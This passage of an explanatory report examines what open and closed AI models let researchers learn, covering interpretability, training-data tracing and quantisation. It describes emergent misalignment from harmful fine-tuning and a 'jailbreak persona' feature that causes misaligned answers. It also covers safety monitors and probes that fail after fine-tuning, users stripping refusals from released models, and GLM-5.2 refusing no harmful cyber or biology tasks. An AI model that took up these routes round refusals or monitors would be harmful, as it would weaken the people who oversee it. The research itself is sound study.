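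Outsiders studied the same question in open-weight models. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Turner and colleagues produced the effect with LoRA, and Soligo and colleagues found similar directions in the activations of separately fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated much of OpenAI's analysis on four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They loaded the weights at 4-bit precision, fine-tuned the models with LoRA on harmful medical, legal or security advice, and used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had published.

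The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35% of the time. The features that increased included some for jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), sarcasm and manipulation, much as in GPT-4o. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature for a "harmful jailbreak persona" produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, without any harmful fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect in the three models where Vetter and colleagues tested them. Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen had already found three of the four effective features in Llama, using a different selection method.

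They could also go beyond OpenAI's question. The models' training data are secret, so to find out what kind of text the features come from, they searched a million web pages from a public collection. The pages that activated the features most included stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from them led to misaligned answers up to 10% of the time. Their largest model has 27 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for much larger ones.

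| | Hosted fine-tuning of GPT-4o | OpenAI's own access to GPT-4o | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Find and alter the features involved | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use the model's own pre-training data | No | Yes | Only if published |
| Let outsiders repeat the work | Yes, while the service lasts | Only the tests of behaviour | Yes |

The open-weight studies make OpenAI's explanation more believable, since different people found much the same pattern in different models. They do not confirm it for GPT-4o, and nobody outside OpenAI can. This limit matters most when results from open and closed models disagree, as they did on rhyming in Qwen and Claude.

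### Access without release

AI companies also study their own models and publish findings. This research is valuable because companies can use data and model versions that outsiders lack, as in the OpenAI study. Anthropic's circuit tracing of Claude is another example. But the companies decide which questions to ask and which results to publish.

A second reply is that a company can give researchers more access without releasing the weights. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published research and interviewed researchers to find out what access they needed. Some had dropped projects because the behaviour they wanted to study appeared only in the most capable models, which they could not examine. Sampling from the model was enough for many evaluations, but interpretability research often needed more than that.

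Bucknall and Trager recommend research APIs for trusted researchers. These would identify the model being run, keep old versions available, provide the scores the model uses to choose tokens, allow fine-tuning, and offer related models that differ in one respect, such as size. This would largely solve the versioning problem and reduce the other two. For example, researchers could have compared older versions and related models to properly settle the argument about GPT-4 and prime numbers. The core recommendations do not include access to activations, although Bucknall and Trager expect this to become important if interpretability methods mature. Without that access, outsiders could repeat Betley's experiment but not OpenAI's search for the features responsible.

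In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could check a company's claims on the actual model, which no study of open-weight models can do. Other scientists would still have to trust the evaluators' report unless they received the same access, which the company would control.

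Companies have commercial and security reasons for secrecy. Details of a model's design help competitors, and detailed outputs such as token probabilities make it easier to train a copy. Bucknall and Trager note that keeping a model behind an API makes misuse much easier to prevent and gives governments time to prepare. Knowing exactly how a filter works may also make it easier to evade.

These reasons justify some kinds of secrecy better than others. Activations and weights could reveal a great deal, so a company that shares them with outsiders needs strict security. Keeping an old version available takes computing power but reveals little that users couldn't already learn from it. A company could also disclose that it adds a system prompt, or publish the prompt, as Anthropic does in part for Claude. Either step would make experiments on closed models easier to interpret without exposing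 the weights.

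## What weights alone do not reveal

Researchers who download a model can find out what it does and, with effort, how it does it. They usually can't find out where its abilities came from, because most developers of open-weight models publish only the finished weights, not the training data. The table lists four questions that researchers can't answer from the weights alone and what a developer would have to release to answer them.

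| Question | What else it takes |
|---|---|
| Had the model already seen the answers to a test? | Training data |
| Which documents taught it a behaviour? | Training data, and ideally checkpoints |
| When did an ability appear? | Checkpoints, and ideally the order of the data |
| Did the design or the data cause it? | Data and training code, or models that differ in one respect |

Much of the evidence comes from two families of fully open models. EleutherAI released Pythia in 2023 for research on how models learn. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, develops Olmo (originally spelled OLMo).

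### Test questions in the training data

A researcher who has only a model's weights and suspects it was trained on a test's questions can check whether it recites any of them word for word, but this misses reworded copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such copies in Olmo 3's training data. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the pre-training data, about 260 GB of text in total. One model found the passages most similar in meaning to each test question, and another judged whether learning to solve the problem in a passage would be enough to solve the question.

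Every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces had at least one match in Ai2's training data. Ai2 had filtered the data for copies, but when the researchers ran its filter on the matches, it caught only 5.8% of those for CodeForces and 0.1% of those for MBPP. The definition of a match is broad, though. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and almost any large collection of code will contain such a function. The researchers also found exact copies, which are harder to excuse. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was in the reinforcement learning data, an error Ai2 has since fixed.

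To measure the effect on scores, the group used MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, because their search had found no copies of it. They reworded half of its 250 questions four times each and put the resulting 500 examples into a fine-tuning set of 10,000. After ten passes through the data, models trained on this set scored higher on the other half of the test than models trained on a clean set, by 11.4 percentage points for Olmo 3 7B, 9.9 for Qwen3 8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5 9B. The Olmo figure is the least reliable, because part of it comes from a late drop in the score of the model trained on the clean set.

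Qwen's training data are secret, but the experiment still worked because both versions of each Qwen model started from the same weights. Open weights are therefore enough to show that contamination can raise scores, but measuring how much contamination there is requires the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo is unusually contaminated, since that would punish its developer for letting them examine its training data.

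### Matching answers to training text

OLMoTrace, a tool from Ai2, finds passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in the model's training data. For Olmo 2 32B, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens, according to *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025).

The speed comes from sorting the data in advance. For every position in the training text, the index has an entry for the text that starts there, and the entries are in alphabetical order, as in a dictionary. Each comparison halves the range still to search, so about 42 comparisons are enough for 4.6 trillion entries. Suppose the answer contains "the cat sat on the mat" and the closest entries are these:

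- the cat sat on a chair
- the cat sat on the sofa

The phrase isn't in the index, but it would go between these two entries. The longest match from this starting point must be with one of them, and here it is "the cat sat on the". The tool repeats the search from every token in the answer and discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

Most of the remaining matches are ordinary phrases. To find the unusual ones, the tool multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match,

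$$\prod_i p(x_i),$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the share of all training tokens that are $x_i$. Long matches with rare words get the lowest values. The tool keeps the lowest-scoring matches, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and shows up to ten documents for each, with the most relevant first. On a scale from 0 to 3, a language model gave the top document an average relevance of 1.82.

Liu and colleagues caution that a match between an answer and a training document doesn't show that the document caused the answer. In one of their examples, Olmo solves a competition problem and writes that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The same line of working appears in its training data. Olmo may have memorised it, but a model that could do the calculation would write much the same thing. When a phrase appears in thousands of documents, the tool also doesn't show which of them influenced the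 answer, if any did.

The tool can also miss a real source that uses different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on those longer than 15 it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

### Estimating a document's influence

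Influence methods try to estimate cause more directly. In training, a document $d$ produces a gradient $g_d$, and the program moves the weights a small step $\eta$ against it. For a test question $q$ with gradient $g_q$, this changes the model's error by about

$$-\eta\,(g_q \cdot g_d).$$

If a model's gradients for a document and a question point in similar directions, training on the document makes the model better at answering the question. Anyone with the weights can compare these gradients for any text, but they need the training data to tell whether the model was trained on it. This problem arose in the emergent misalignment study of Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

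Glenn Matlin, Chandreyi Chakraborty and their colleagues at Georgia Tech used a refined version of the method on Olmo 3 7B. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, they sampled 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in its training data, from 576 categories of topic and format. Estimates for single documents were too noisy to use, so the team combined them by category. They then compared four tests of reasoning and factual knowledge in both social and scientific subjects.

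*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) found that social reasoning drew heavily on literature, customer support conversations and other writing about people dealing with one another, while knowledge of social science depended more on expository text, as did the two scientific tests. The team then trained the model further to "unlearn" the most influential documents on literature. Its social reasoning score fell by more than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. The paper calls this "partial causal validation". The qualifier is sensible, because unlearning can damage a model in ways that leaving the documents out from the start would not.

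Goodfire, an interpretability company, got closer to a proper experiment by changing the training itself. It studied preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This stage had made Olmo more capable but also more likely to comply with harmful requests, for example when a user presented them as fiction. Ai2 reports that Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the "better" answer complied and the "worse" one refused. Goodfire could then alter those pairs, train again and compare the result with Ai2's official checkpoints. The method also revealed that Olmo had become more likely to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change researchers would have been unlikely to test for.

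### Following a model through training

For Pythia, EleutherAI trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of two versions of the Pile, a public text collection. It saved 154 checkpoints per model and gave every size the same text in the same order. A researcher can therefore look up when a model trained on a given passage and compare the checkpoints from before and after.

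Lesci and colleagues used this in 2024 to measure memorisation. A model gets better at predicting all text as it trains, so a better prediction of one passage doesn't prove that the model remembers it. They subtracted the improvement on text it hadn't yet trained on:

$$\text{memorisation} = \Delta_{\text{seen}} - \Delta_{\text{unseen}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in average log-probability between two checkpoints. If it rises by 0.15 for the passages in question and by 0.05 for the unseen text, memorisation accounts for 0.10. They found that larger models memorise more strongly and for longer, and that the effect depends on the order of the data and the size of the training steps. Pythia's developers had found earlier that a passage's place in the order made little difference to whether a model could recite it. The two results may be compatible, because a model can become better at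 predicting a passage without being able to recite it.

Checkpoints also show how mechanisms form. Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, including the one that completes sentences about Mary and John. The same kinds of attention head appeared after similar amounts of text in models of different sizes. Later in training, some heads stopped performing their function and others began performing it, while the overall procedure stayed much the same. A circuit diagram of a finished model may therefore describe the procedure correctly but provide little general information about which heads carry it out.

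Pythia is now dated, and its largest model scores around chance on the MMLU exam. In November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, a modern equivalent with five sizes from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and 1,707 checkpoints. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that even the smallest model answers multiple-choice questions well above chance, so researchers can't see some abilities they might want to study emerge as model size increases. They can still use the checkpoints to look for when in training these abilities appear. Training the smallest model takes about a day on eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, so a university could afford to retrain it with something changed.

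### Separating design from data

If Qwen beats Llama at mathematics, the reason could be its architecture, its data or the way Alibaba trained it. Researchers can't tell which from the weights alone, because the models differ in all three. A fair test would compare models that differ in only one.

K2 Horizon, a set of six models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, allows some comparisons of this kind. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) reports that four of the models share the same 22 trillion tokens of pre-training text. One 36-billion-parameter model nearly matches a conventional 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, while using a seventh as many parameters for each token. Because the data is the same, this efficiency probably comes from the design. But the model has two new components, a mixture-of-experts version of part of the attention mechanism and a new kind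 of gate, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

Chance can also make two models differ. Michaelov and colleagues recommend repeating a training run with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. In 2025 van der Wal and colleagues published nine extra runs for each of five small Pythia-style models. Most runs developed in much the same way, but a few were outliers. A researcher who had only an outlier would have drawn the wrong conclusion, and nobody repeats a training run nine times to check for this in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

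### Whether open weights are enough

James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI argues in *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that open weights let people run a model but don't show whether they can trust it, improve it or build on it. He calls such releases "open distribution". Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?*, published a few days earlier, in July 2026, similarly says trust should rest on evidence that independent researchers can examine, not on a developer's assurances. Both organisations have an interest in the matter, since Ai2 builds fully open models and Landay wants universities to build leading systems.

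The studies above support them on questions about training. But researchers can learn how a finished model does something without its training data, just as a biologist can work out how a heart pumps blood without knowing how it evolved. Wang and colleagues found the circuit for Mary and John in GPT-2 small without the model's training data, which OpenAI has never released. Landay therefore goes too far when he says that without the data, researchers can only watch a finished system from the outside and guess.

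Studying a model's weights, like dissecting an animal, can reveal a structure without explaining how it arose. In giraffes, a nerve from the brain to the larynx runs down the neck, around an artery near the heart and back up. Dissection reveals this route, but the reason for it lies in the giraffe's fish-like ancestors. The explanation for GPT-2's backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables other heads, may likewise lie in how OpenAI trained the model.

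Developers have several reasons to withhold data. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety when it declined to describe how it built the dataset. Copyright is another likely reason. Meta named Books3, a collection of pirated books, as a data source in its paper on the first LLaMA, and authors who sued the company in July 2023 quoted that disclosure. Meta didn't list the data sources in its Llama 2 paper, published the same month. The Pile also contained Books3, which the site hosting it removed in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Web text also includes personal details and sometimes hazardous information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a search tool makes such material easier to find.

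A developer could avoid some of these problems by describing its data without publishing them. Stanford HAI would accept this if the description was thorough and open to audit. But Spiesberger and colleagues needed the data themselves to search for test questions, as did Matlin's team to calculate gradients. A better compromise might be for the developer to run the searches itself. OLMoTrace works for any model whose provider holds the data, although it would still display short extracts.

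### The gap in capability

Fully open models are usually less capable than the best open-weight ones. Ai2's latest flagship is Olmo 3.1, a December 2025 update that *Olmo 3* announces, and Ai2 listed no successor in its news up to November 2026. The largest Olmo 3 models have 32 billion parameters. When Olmo 3 came out, Interconnects, whose author worked on it, claimed that it included the best base model of that size. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out seven months after Olmo 3.1, is nearly 90 times as large.

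Among small models, the gap can be close to zero. On Ai2's own set of tests, the largest Olmicro model averages 56.5 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B averages 56.7, although SmolLM3 trained on more than twice as many tokens.

K2 Horizon gives a better idea of the gap at the top. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave K2 Horizon's 375-billion-parameter model 47 points on its general index in September 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Kimi K3 had scored 57 in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. The ten-point difference is approximate because Artificial Analysis periodically revises the index. K3 also has more than seven times as many parameters, which may account for much of the difference.

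The label "fully open-source" also needs checking. On 3 September, Reuters described K2 Horizon as a complete release in *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. The next day, Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *K2 Horizon* that the promised training data were still missing. According to Xing's November paper, all the materials are available.

Publishing training data limits a developer to text it is willing to show to competitors and copyright holders, although publication doesn't itself make a model worse. As a result, the models that researchers can trace back to their training data rarely have the abilities researchers most want to explain.

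## How open access can make understanding harder

Missing training data limit what researchers can learn from open weights, but open release can also make models harder to understand. People compress and retrain models after researchers have studied them, and they adopt techniques that nobody has fully explained. Researchers tend to study small models because they are convenient. Developers can also use published findings to make models more capable, even if nobody understands the resulting models any better. Closed models share some of these problems, so openness isn't always the cause.

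### Studying one version and running another

Researchers usually study a model at 16 bits, but many people run it quantised to 4 bits. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) calls the use of interpretability tools on quantised models "preliminary", and the results so far seem to conflict.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, examined individual features in Gemma 2 2B. Duan ran the same 500,000 tokens through the original model and through copies with weights rounded to between 8 and 4 bits. One of Google DeepMind's public sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which stayed fixed, converted the activations of every version into features. If a feature's activation on token $t$ is $x_t$ in the original and $y_t$ in the copy, the correlation between them is

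$$c = \frac{\overline{xy} - \bar{x}\,\bar{y}}{s_x\,s_y},$$

where the bars denote averages over all the tokens, and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of the two sets of activations. Duan counted a feature as surviving if $c$ was above 0.9. Suppose a feature's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 2 and 4. If rounding changes them to 0, 0, 4 and 2, the correlation is 0.64 and the feature fails. If rounding halves all four, the correlation is still 1, so the test ignores changes in overall strength.

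The table covers features that were active on more than one token in a thousand in the original model.

| Bits | Change in perplexity | Correlation above 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 | Below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved, but nearly a fifth of the features failed the test. At 5 bits and above, most failures were partial. The share of features that survive depends heavily on the cut-off. In Pythia-70M, the other model Duan tested, 62% of features survived at 6 bits with a cut-off of 0.9, but 80% would have survived with 0.8 and 44% with 0.95. Features with high peak activations were by far the most likely to survive, so researchers can at least predict which findings to recheck.

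These figures probably overstate the damage in the files most people download. Duan used plain rounding with one scale per matrix row, so thousands of weights shared a scale, whereas llama.cpp's Q4_K has a scale for every 32 weights. Duan's 4-bit version of Gemma had 46% higher perplexity than the original, while Q4_K_M raised perplexity by only 3% in Kurt's tests of Llama 3.1 8B.

The improvement at 7 bits is also weak evidence, because the original model's perplexity on WikiText-2 was implausibly high. Duan measured 459 with the main method and 46 with a second one that gave the model more context. Kurt measured 7.32 for Llama on the same articles. Different tokenizers make the comparison inexact, but a gap this large suggests a fault in the setup, perhaps a missing start marker.

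Broader measurements changed less. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions of six models. In the first layer of one model, OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons never activated on the test data at 16 bits, compared with 23.43% at 4 bits. But these percentages don't show whether the same neurons were inactive in both versions, or whether the active ones still responded to the same things.

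In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) deleted half the weights in the main matrices of Gemma 2 2B. The original model's SAE described the reduced model nearly as well as an SAE trained from scratch on the reduced model. An SAE can reconstruct activations well overall even if its weaker features now respond to different tokens, so this result is compatible with Duan's.

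Steering directions also seem fairly stable under quantisation. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, computed steering vectors separately in the 16-bit and quantised versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 in NF4, the 4-bit format from QLoRA. They did not test whether a vector from the original model still works in the quantised one.

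Whether 0.945 is high depends on how much two estimates of the same direction would differ by chance. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, calculates the similarity to expect from two halves of the same data:

$$\text{expected similarity} \approx \frac{1}{1+4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples of each kind, $d$ is the number of activations, and $\rho$ is the distance between the two kinds relative to the spread within each. In a small Qwen model, with 89 harmful and 89 harmless prompts, chance alone gives a similarity of about 0.98. The direction linked to refusing requests had a similarity of 0.965 between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions, so Varshney concluded that it had rotated. At 8 bits the similarity was 0.9999, with no detectable change.

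Most users mainly need to know whether compression changes a model's answers. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 models in the llama.cpp formats that people download, asking each to use and define 429 rare words. At about 2.6 bits per weight, IBM's Granite 4.0-H-1B no longer recognised "dirge" as a word, but wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe" when told to use it. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost 20 to 67% of their correct definitions at the lowest precision tested. The higher-precision Q4_K_M format caused no significant loss in any model with at least a billion parameters.

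Perplexity was again a poor predictor of how many definitions a model lost. It rose by 48% in the Granite model, which lost 44% of its definitions, and by 45% in Qwen2.5 7B, which lost only 4%. Two providers' 2-bit files of the same Llama model lost 61% and 44% of their definitions. An interpretability finding may therefore hold for one file but not another, even if both have the same name and bit width.

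### Comparing the versions directly

Fine-tuning can change a model's internals more than quantisation does. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane et al., 2024) found that SAEs trained on the base versions of Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model also worked on the chat versions. An SAE for the first Gemma 2B did not, apparently because fine-tuning had changed that model's weights much more. Varshney summarises a second study by Duan, in which probes ranked examples almost as well after quantisation as before, and fine-tuning was the main hazard for the probes.

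A safety monitor can rank cases well and still fail. If every score shifts by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but a fixed alarm threshold ends up in the wrong place. In an artificial example from Varshney, such a shift lowers accuracy from 73.5% to 55%.

Researchers who have both versions of a model can study the change itself, which they call model diffing. OpenAI did this when it compared GPT-4o's features before and after training on bad advice. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers introduced the crosscoder, an SAE that reads the activations of two models, $x_A$ and $x_B$, and rebuilds both from one shared list of features $f$:

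$$f = g(W_A x_A + W_B x_B + b), \qquad \hat{x}_A = D_A f + c_A, \qquad \hat{x}_B = D_B f + c_B.$$

Each feature has a column in $D_A$ and another in $D_B$. If its column is close to zero in $D_A$ but not in $D_B$, only model B seems to use it. But Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in 2025 that, in Gemma 2 2B, the penalty that keeps features sparse sometimes pushed the base model's column to zero even though that model used the concept. When they enforced sparsity differently, more of the features that appeared new were actually new, including some for refusals and for false information in a question.

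Later that year, Minder and colleagues tried a simpler method on models fine-tuned for narrow purposes. They averaged the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Steering with that average difference produced text resembling the fine-tuning data, so anyone with both sets of weights could get a good idea of what the model had been fine-tuned on.

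Thousands of people can make altered copies of an open model, and researchers can't study every copy. But anyone can compare a copy with the original. A company that serves a closed model can quantise or fine-tune it without telling anyone, and outsiders can't examine the model before or after the change.

### Techniques that spread before anyone explains them

Public code shows what a technique does but not always why its inventor chose it. Kawrakow's first proposal for llama.cpp's K-quants explained the idea of compressing the scales, but according to Levine and colleagues, nobody explained the design decisions behind the finished formats. How the formats arrange their bits in memory also has little documentation, and some of the odder arrangements may suit particular chips. Levine's team still supported 21 quantisation formats in a web browser because they could read the llama.cpp code.

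The missing explanations matter more when a format fails. Singh and colleagues found three unusable 2-bit files in the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. One of them, a version of Qwen2.5 3B, produced strings of digits and fragments in mixed scripts, and had a perplexity of 21,797, compared with 9.04 for the original. Users could download all three without warning. The researchers couldn't tell whether the conversions had gone wrong or the models cannot work at so few bits.

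The software around a model can have less obvious faults. Gerganov wrote in the first instructions for llama.cpp that he had "no idea if it works correctly". In a March 2026 comment that Willison reposted, he said people struggle to find local models that work well as coding agents because different developers make the client, the chat template and the program that runs the model. He wrote that what a user sees is "with very high probability still broken in some subtle way along that chain". Researchers who test a model through the same chain may blame the model for a mistake in its template.

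Open projects let unexplained techniques spread quickly, but companies adopt them too. In 2020 Noam Shazeer of Google published the type of MLP layer that Meta later used in LLaMA. He did not explain why it worked and attributed its success to "divine benevolence". When a technique is developed in public, an explanation can also follow soon after. Users tested bloc97's formula for longer context windows and found a flaw, and the YaRN paper then explained how to treat each frequency.

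A company that runs a closed model controls every step of building and running it, so it can find and fix faults more easily. But outsiders may never learn which techniques it uses.

### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Researchers keep studying small models because they fit on one GPU and public tools for them already exist, but larger models may not work the same way. GPT-2 small, the model in the study of Mary and John, has about 124 million parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than 20,000 times as many.

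Some findings from small models carry over to larger ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text and "Harry" appears again, the head raises the probability of "Potter". Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that such heads appear in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their causal evidence was strongest for very small models, and their evidence for larger ones was mostly correlational. In 2023 a DeepMind team applied standard methods such as activation patching to Chinchilla, a closed model with 70 billion parameters. They found the heads that determine the answer letter in multiple-choice questions, but could only partly explain what information those heads use.

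*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) gives a more practical reason for optimism. Its method learns a mapping between two models' activations and uses it to transfer a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from one model to the other. Starting from a smaller model's SAE can roughly halve the compute needed to train one for a larger model. The experiments used GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma models, all small by current standards.

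Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, provide the clearest evidence against assuming that small-model results transfer. They disabled the heads that retrieve "Mary" in six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. To compare models fairly, they looked at the point where the disabled heads had together contributed 0.5 to the difference between the two names' logits. They then measured how far the difference actually fell:

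$$\text{remaining loss} = \text{contribution removed} - \text{repair by the rest of the model}.$$

In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network contributed about 0.55, so the correct name ended up slightly further ahead than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it contributed only about 0.12, leaving a loss of 0.38. Part of the reason is that small models have heads that strongly reduce the correct name's score, but reduce it less when the signal they respond to weakens. These heads lower the score by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest model can recover less of the score this way.

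Someone who disabled the retrieval heads in the small model might conclude that they hardly matter. Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend in the OPT family, and also when they quantised or pruned heads instead of disabling them. The planning experiments on Qwen3 could mislead in the same way, because a researcher who had only the two smallest models would have found little sign of planning ahead.

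Size can also have the opposite effect. Singh and colleagues found that in five of six model families, the largest model lost a smaller share of its definitions than the smallest. The two results are compatible, but neither could safely have been predicted from the other. Gupta's team compared models with equal amounts of damage, whereas rounding every weight to the same number of bits may damage a large model less to begin with.

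Researchers choose small models because of the cost of hardware and the habit of building on existing tools, not because of openness. Companies also experiment on small models, but they can check the results on their largest ones. To do the same, outsiders need someone to release a large model, and then need either the money to run it or access to a service such as NDIF.

### Whether published findings mainly help capabilities

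In April 2023 AI safety researchers debated whether to publish interpretability work. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported the research but urged researchers to keep their results private once these could significantly advance AI capabilities. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan responded to such concerns by arguing that no single rule fits every finding. They proposed sharing the riskiest findings with a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

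Induction heads are the best-known example of the risk. In December 2022 Fu, Dao and colleagues were trying to improve state-space models, which keep a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones, and so need less computation on long texts. To find out why these models predicted text less well than Transformers, the group tested them on artificial tasks, including one based on induction heads. Existing state-space models did badly, so the group designed a new layer, H3, that could do the tasks. A 125-million-parameter model with H3 and only two attention layers beat an ordinary Transformer by 1.0 points of perplexity on web text.

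This work continued with Mamba, a state-space model that its developers also tested on induction. IBM's Granite 4.0-H models, including the one that could no longer define "dirge", combine attention with a later version of Mamba. Interpretability deserves only part of the credit, though, because another of the H3 group's tests came from older research on memory and might have exposed the same weakness.

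One study of open-weight models is harder to classify as helping either capabilities or understanding. In September 2023, Xiao and colleagues found that many attention heads in Llama 2 and other downloadable models attend heavily to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are. This explained why models broke down when software deleted the oldest tokens to save memory. When the group kept the first four tokens along with the recent ones, a model could run stably over millions of tokens, although it still couldn't use the deleted text. OpenAI later built a related mechanism into gpt-oss.

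One reply to Soares is that such gains are small compared with those from more computing power, more data and trial and error. Nobody has measured this well, and one important finding could change the comparison. Secrecy also harms interpretability itself by making its claims harder to check, and many of them have failed when other people checked them. Because the methods were public, researchers could show that SAEs score well even on models with random weights.

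Publishing a finding is also separate from releasing model weights. Anthropic found induction heads partly in models it never released, and the H3 group needed only a written description to build on the finding. A company can also use private findings to improve its own closed models without outsiders learning anything. This complicates Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal, because many of the experts best able to check a risky finding work for the companies that could most easily exploit it.

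## Why safeguards are hard to keep on released weights

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, which it can't take back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses these two cases to illustrate how developers lose the ability to withdraw a model once they publish its weights.

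Some safeguards against harmful use are part of the weights, and others are part of the service that runs them.

| Safeguard | Where it is | What happens after release |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge the model never learned | Weights | The gap remains until someone fills it |
| Trained refusals | Weights | The model still refuses by default |
| Filters on requests and answers | Service | Anyone running a copy can leave them out |
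| Identity checks and account monitoring | Service | The developer can't see what people do with private copies |
| Updates | Service | Old copies stay as they were |
| Withdrawal | Service | The developer can stop offering the model, but existing copies still work |

Users can modify a released model so that it no longer refuses requests, and Casper and colleagues say people have altered thousands of text models for this purpose.

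A company that hosts an open-weight model can still filter requests and monitor its own customers, but these measures don't affect people who run the model elsewhere. Closed models aren't fully secure either, because some prompts get past both refusals and filters, but their developers can fix the problem for all users.

Casper and colleagues argue that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make this difficult and expensive. They describe 16 open technical problems in choosing training data, training, testing and releasing models, and tracking them after release. They leave out filters on requests and answers because users can easily disable them.

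### GLM-5.2 and its developer's choices

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The non-profit SaferAI tested it on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks and was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in these areas.

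SaferAI found no refusals even through Z.ai's own API, where the company could have filtered requests or checked who was sending them, whether or not the weights were public. Z.ai could also have trained the model to refuse. The result therefore reflects Z.ai's choices, and a closed model from the same company could have behaved the same way.

Other open-weight models do refuse. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss scored zero on one set of sensitive biology questions because it would not answer them. GLM-5.2 may not be completely permissive either. CAISI found that its safeguards allowed help with developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. If they blocked any, SaferAI's result probably depends on the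 tasks it chose.

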